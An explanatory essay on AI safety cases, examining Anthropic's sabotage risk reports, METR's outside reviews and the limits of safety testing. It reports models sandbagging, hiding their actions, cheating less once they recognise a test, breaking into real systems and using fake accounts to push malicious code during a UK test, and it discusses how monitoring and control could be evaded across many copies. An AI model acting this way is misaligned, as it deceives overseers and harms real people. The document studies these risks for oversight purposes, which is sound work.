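A hypothetical model does AI research better than any person, has passed every test for dangerous abilities and reasons in words its developers can still read. Amodei would accept it if outside evaluators agreed that the safeguards were adequate, but he would not let it build its successors without human oversight. The model could also meet Altman and Brockman's standard, because people can still monitor it. They would object once its reasoning became too hard to follow.

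Kapoor and Narayanan do not regard safety as a property of a model, so even if a capable model did well on every safety test, they would ask where it was going to be used. The AI Futures Project would consider it a mistake to build the model now, whatever the test results, because nobody yet knows with high confidence how to make the models that come after it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid training it. Good test results would not reassure them, because the tests were run while people could still switch the model off.

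## What it takes to show that a system is safe enough

Wherever a society sets the limit on acceptable risk, a developer still has to show that a particular system falls within it. Other dangerous industries often do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators, who until then mainly had to follow detailed rules, now had to work out what could go wrong on their own platform and argue that they had it under control.

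### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim precise enough to be wrong. Its author breaks this into supporting claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the real world. An invented case for a hospital's scheduling agent might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent will cause a patient to miss urgent treatment less than once in ten years |
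| Supporting claims | It rarely cancels urgent appointments, and nurses notice when it does |
| Evidence | Results from 50,000 simulated days, and a trial in which nurses caught 98% of planted errors |
| Assumptions | Real patients resemble the simulated ones, and nurses stay as careful as they were in the trial |

If the nurses get used to the agent and stop checking, the case fails even though all its evidence is accurate.

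Claims that an advanced AI system is safe enough mostly rely on three arguments: the system can't do the harm, safeguards would stop it, or it wouldn't try. Inability is the easiest to check. Testers try hard to get the model to do something dangerous, and if it keeps failing, they don't need to know whether it would try on its own.

But this argument weakens as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), serious sabotage is very unlikely at one extreme, where models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce, and "highly plausible" at the other, where models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. AI companies are trying to build models that can work this way.

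As models become more capable, they get better at getting round safeguards, so safety cases have to depend more on the argument that the model wouldn't try. That argument could in principle hold at any level of ability. But it is the hardest to support, because testers can measure what a model does and can't, so far, measure what it would do in every situation.

### Eight routes to sabotage

The misalignment section of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public attempts at such a case. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable one called Model 2, which only the company's own staff use. The danger it considers is that a model with extensive access to a powerful organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways:

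| What the model undermines | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Doing poor work across the whole field (called sandbagging), or undermining particular projects |
| Later models | Hiding flaws in code for future misaligned models to use, or corrupting their training data |
| The developer's control | Copying its own weights to outside computers, or running inside the company without permission |
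| Other organisations | Undermining research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments |

Most of these would not kill anyone directly. In February, Anthropic's example of a serious enough effect was one that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%, such as from 2% to 3%.

The case does not cover honest mistakes. Under the definition Mowshowitz quotes, a model's computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Scheming counts as misaligned even if it leaves no visible trace.

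Anthropic claims that the eight pathways are enough to assess the risk. Mowshowitz disagrees, because preparing for eight known threats shows little about how a company would handle one that isn't on the list. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for instance, did much of their damage as a side effect of trying to pass a test, which has little in common with the deliberate sabotage on the list.

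### How Anthropic adds up the risk

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after subtracting the harm that safeguards prevent. It divides the risk from the eight pathways into three parts. Known misalignment is misbehaviour that the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each part, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

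> risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

The sum of the three products is the risk from the eight pathways. Anthropic rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
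| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, counting probability | Likely |

Known misbehavior includes breaking rules to finish a task. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview sometimes took "concerning actions" to get around obstacles, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively hidden what they did.

Invented numbers show how the parts combine. In this table, a full catastrophe counts as 100 units of harm:

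| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm | Unmitigated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Unknown and pervasive | 0.5% | 100 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 5% | 10 | 10% | 0.05 |

The total is 0.26 units, equivalent to a 0.26% chance of a full catastrophe. More than three-quarters of the total comes from the least probable kind. Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating the factors.

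### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate them and limit harm. The formula doesn't include this ability, but the evidence for its factors is less reliable if the models have it.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of pervasive misalignment at 5% before looking at any evidence. A clean record lowers that chance to about 0.5% if a misaligned model would show detectable signs 90% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would show them 20% of the time. In the invented example above, raising the probability of pervasive misalignment from 0.5% to 4% and the unmitigated share from 40% to 90% would multiply the total risk by about 14.

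Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false:

| Later claim | Main support | Effect of strong covert capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment does little harm | The misbehaviour that staff have seen mostly served the assigned task | Staff may not have seen the worst of it |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models and alignment tests showed no sign of it | A clean record means much less |
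| Context-dependent misalignment does little expected harm | Similar but weaker evidence, plus the difficulty of carrying out a successful attack | Only the argument from difficulty might survive |
| Safeguards would probably prevent harm | A model would need several attempts, and staff would notice at least one | The model could choose its moment and act once |
| Deliberately planted misalignment poses little risk | It is hard to hide, and few people have a motive to plant it | Only the argument about motive survives |

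Anthropic supports the first claim with tests in which its models were bad at reasoning without writing down the steps, at leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at acting only at opportune moments. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But a model that was good at these things might hide it during the tests, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case. Anthropic also disclosed that grading during training had put pressure on its models' written reasoning. That could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, which would make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

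Some evidence of safety comes from testing how easily training produces misalignment, which doesn't require detecting misbehavior in a deployed model. Anthropic's researchers tried to train misaligned models and reported in April that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. However, they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and said this significantly limited their confidence in the result.

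### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has rated this risk four times in less than a year. The first rating came from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was a practice exercise.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
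| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April, Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of its earlier models because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said that more capable models would need greater rigour.

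The August change followed several cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz objects that the arguments never supported "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately planted misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. These ratings are also hard to prove wrong, since nobody has said what chance of catastrophe counts as "low".

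One of the incidents shows why a clean record can mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth case among them. This case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February assessment. Anthropic did not know about it when it called the risk "very low but not negligible".

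The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although it relies on one Claude model recognising misconduct by others.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. In May, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on staff surveys, which are hard to calibrate, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up research before it could fully automate it. A model can be safe even if the argument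 for its safety is bad, but a regulator who approves it based on that argument is relying on luck.

The August report got a better but still mixed verdict on the same subject. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is the point where automation has made AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to help.

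In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from misalignment was low. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training, so the case for safety could stop holding within a few model generations.

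The review had its own limits, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later study of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them.

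Comparing companies avoids relying on one developer's account of itself. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR studied agents in use inside four companies between 16 February and 16 March. A later progress report by METR (2026) lists some of the evidence. On a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. METR also set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems. It sorted real incidents by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much the agent had deceived people.

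METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust. This is again partly a judgement about ability. Many of the agents in the July break-in ran on newer models, and they organised themselves for several days. That incident was different because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it shows how quickly a judgement based on one month's models can become outdated.

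*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that verifying companies' safety claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the break-in, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, and companies would gain less from hiring friendly investigators. Until then, an outside review is mostly a second opinion from someone who has seen more than the public.

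### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly everything right. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements.

Anthropic has built a harder test, CoBench, from research problems that its staff had already solved. A model has to find the underlying cause of each problem, and Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3%, and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85% could fully replace its research staff.

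That leaves a gap of 22 points, but Model 2 was 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. Another gain of that size would take a model to about 75%, and two would take it past the threshold. The threshold is an estimate, and a model could dangerously speed up research without reaching it.

### Tests that models recognise

A model that can detect when it is being tested can pass every safety test and still behave unsafely in deployment, just as a restaurant that gets advance notice of inspections can pass them all and still have a dirty kitchen the rest of the time.

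Anthropic demonstrated this with an early version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to seek high scores. On coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, this model cheated much less when the instructions described the task as a test for cheating. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test rewarded not cheating. The same description had made little difference to the model's behavior before this training. An obvious test for cheating would therefore have given a reassuring result for the score-seeking model, the version whose cheating it was most important to catch. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary models.

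A dispute over a British test shows how difficult it is to establish that models customers use are safe enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

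Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. If the models recognised the test, the improvement might disappear after release. Even if they didn't recognise it, by the rule of three, 43 runs without an incident would show only that the incident rate is probably below 7%.

Training can also fit a model to a test that the model doesn't recognise as a test. If developers keep adjusting a model's training until it does well on familiar alignment tests, its scores may improve more than its behaviour elsewhere. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether this has happened with the benchmarks that companies publish. Claude's review of the August assessment, which Anthropic included in the report, lists a similar concern.

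### Good work on some tasks and poor work on others

A model can behave well in most situations and badly in a few that matter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models in simulated workplaces and found that some secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled records to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so they are better evidence of which situations can bring out such behaviour than of how common it is.

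Such behaviour is harder to notice when its only sign is poor work. Suppose a model completes 10% of coding tasks when the instructions describe them as safety research, and 15% of matched tasks when the instructions describe them as research to make AI more capable. No single task could reveal the problem, because the model fails most tasks under either description. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need about 690 with each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester would also have to suspect that the description mattered.

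Developers increasingly use models to do safety research, so a model that quietly does it badly could weaken the evidence in the next model's safety case. Poor work across safety research is the first of Anthropic's eight pathways, though Anthropic argues that it would probably notice deliberate sandbagging. Mowshowitz agrees that staff would probably catch sandbagging over time, but is less confident about poor work that comes from a lack of motivation, which already happens to some extent. Outside reviewers and the companies themselves have found that monitoring misses some of the behaviour it should catch.

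### Whether one case covers millions of copies

Anthropic's formula in principle covers any number of copies, because it adds up the harm from every computation, but the evidence is harder to extend to large numbers of copies. The full pilot report from Anthropic (2025) gave stronger reassurance about long covert plans than about harmful one-off actions. A long plan has to stay hidden across many copies or sessions, and each gives people another chance to notice it. A one-off action needs only one copy in the wrong situation, and even very rare situations will come up regularly in a large enough service.

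Running many copies of a system can also help the people monitoring it, if the developer stops every copy as soon as it detects one attempt at sabotage. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection. If attempts come one at a time, the chance that one ever succeeds is only about 9%, however many copies there are. But if 300 copies make an attempt before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A safety case for a large deployment therefore has to show how quickly the developer can detect a problem and stop all the copies, which testing a single copy can't establish.

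The case for safety also has to cover how copies of a system act together. In April, Anthropic cited limited opportunity for collusion as part of its evidence about Mythos Preview. An assumption like that needs new evidence whenever agents gain a new way to exchange messages. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way that nobody had planned.

Finally, a safety case applies to a particular use. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models less likely than harm from use inside the company, but it considers itself only "somewhat likely" to be able to prevent such harm. Customers can connect a model to equipment that its developer never tested, so a hospital or power company would need its own safety case for the system it builds. No safety case for an open-weight model could include the claim that the developer would stop every copy.
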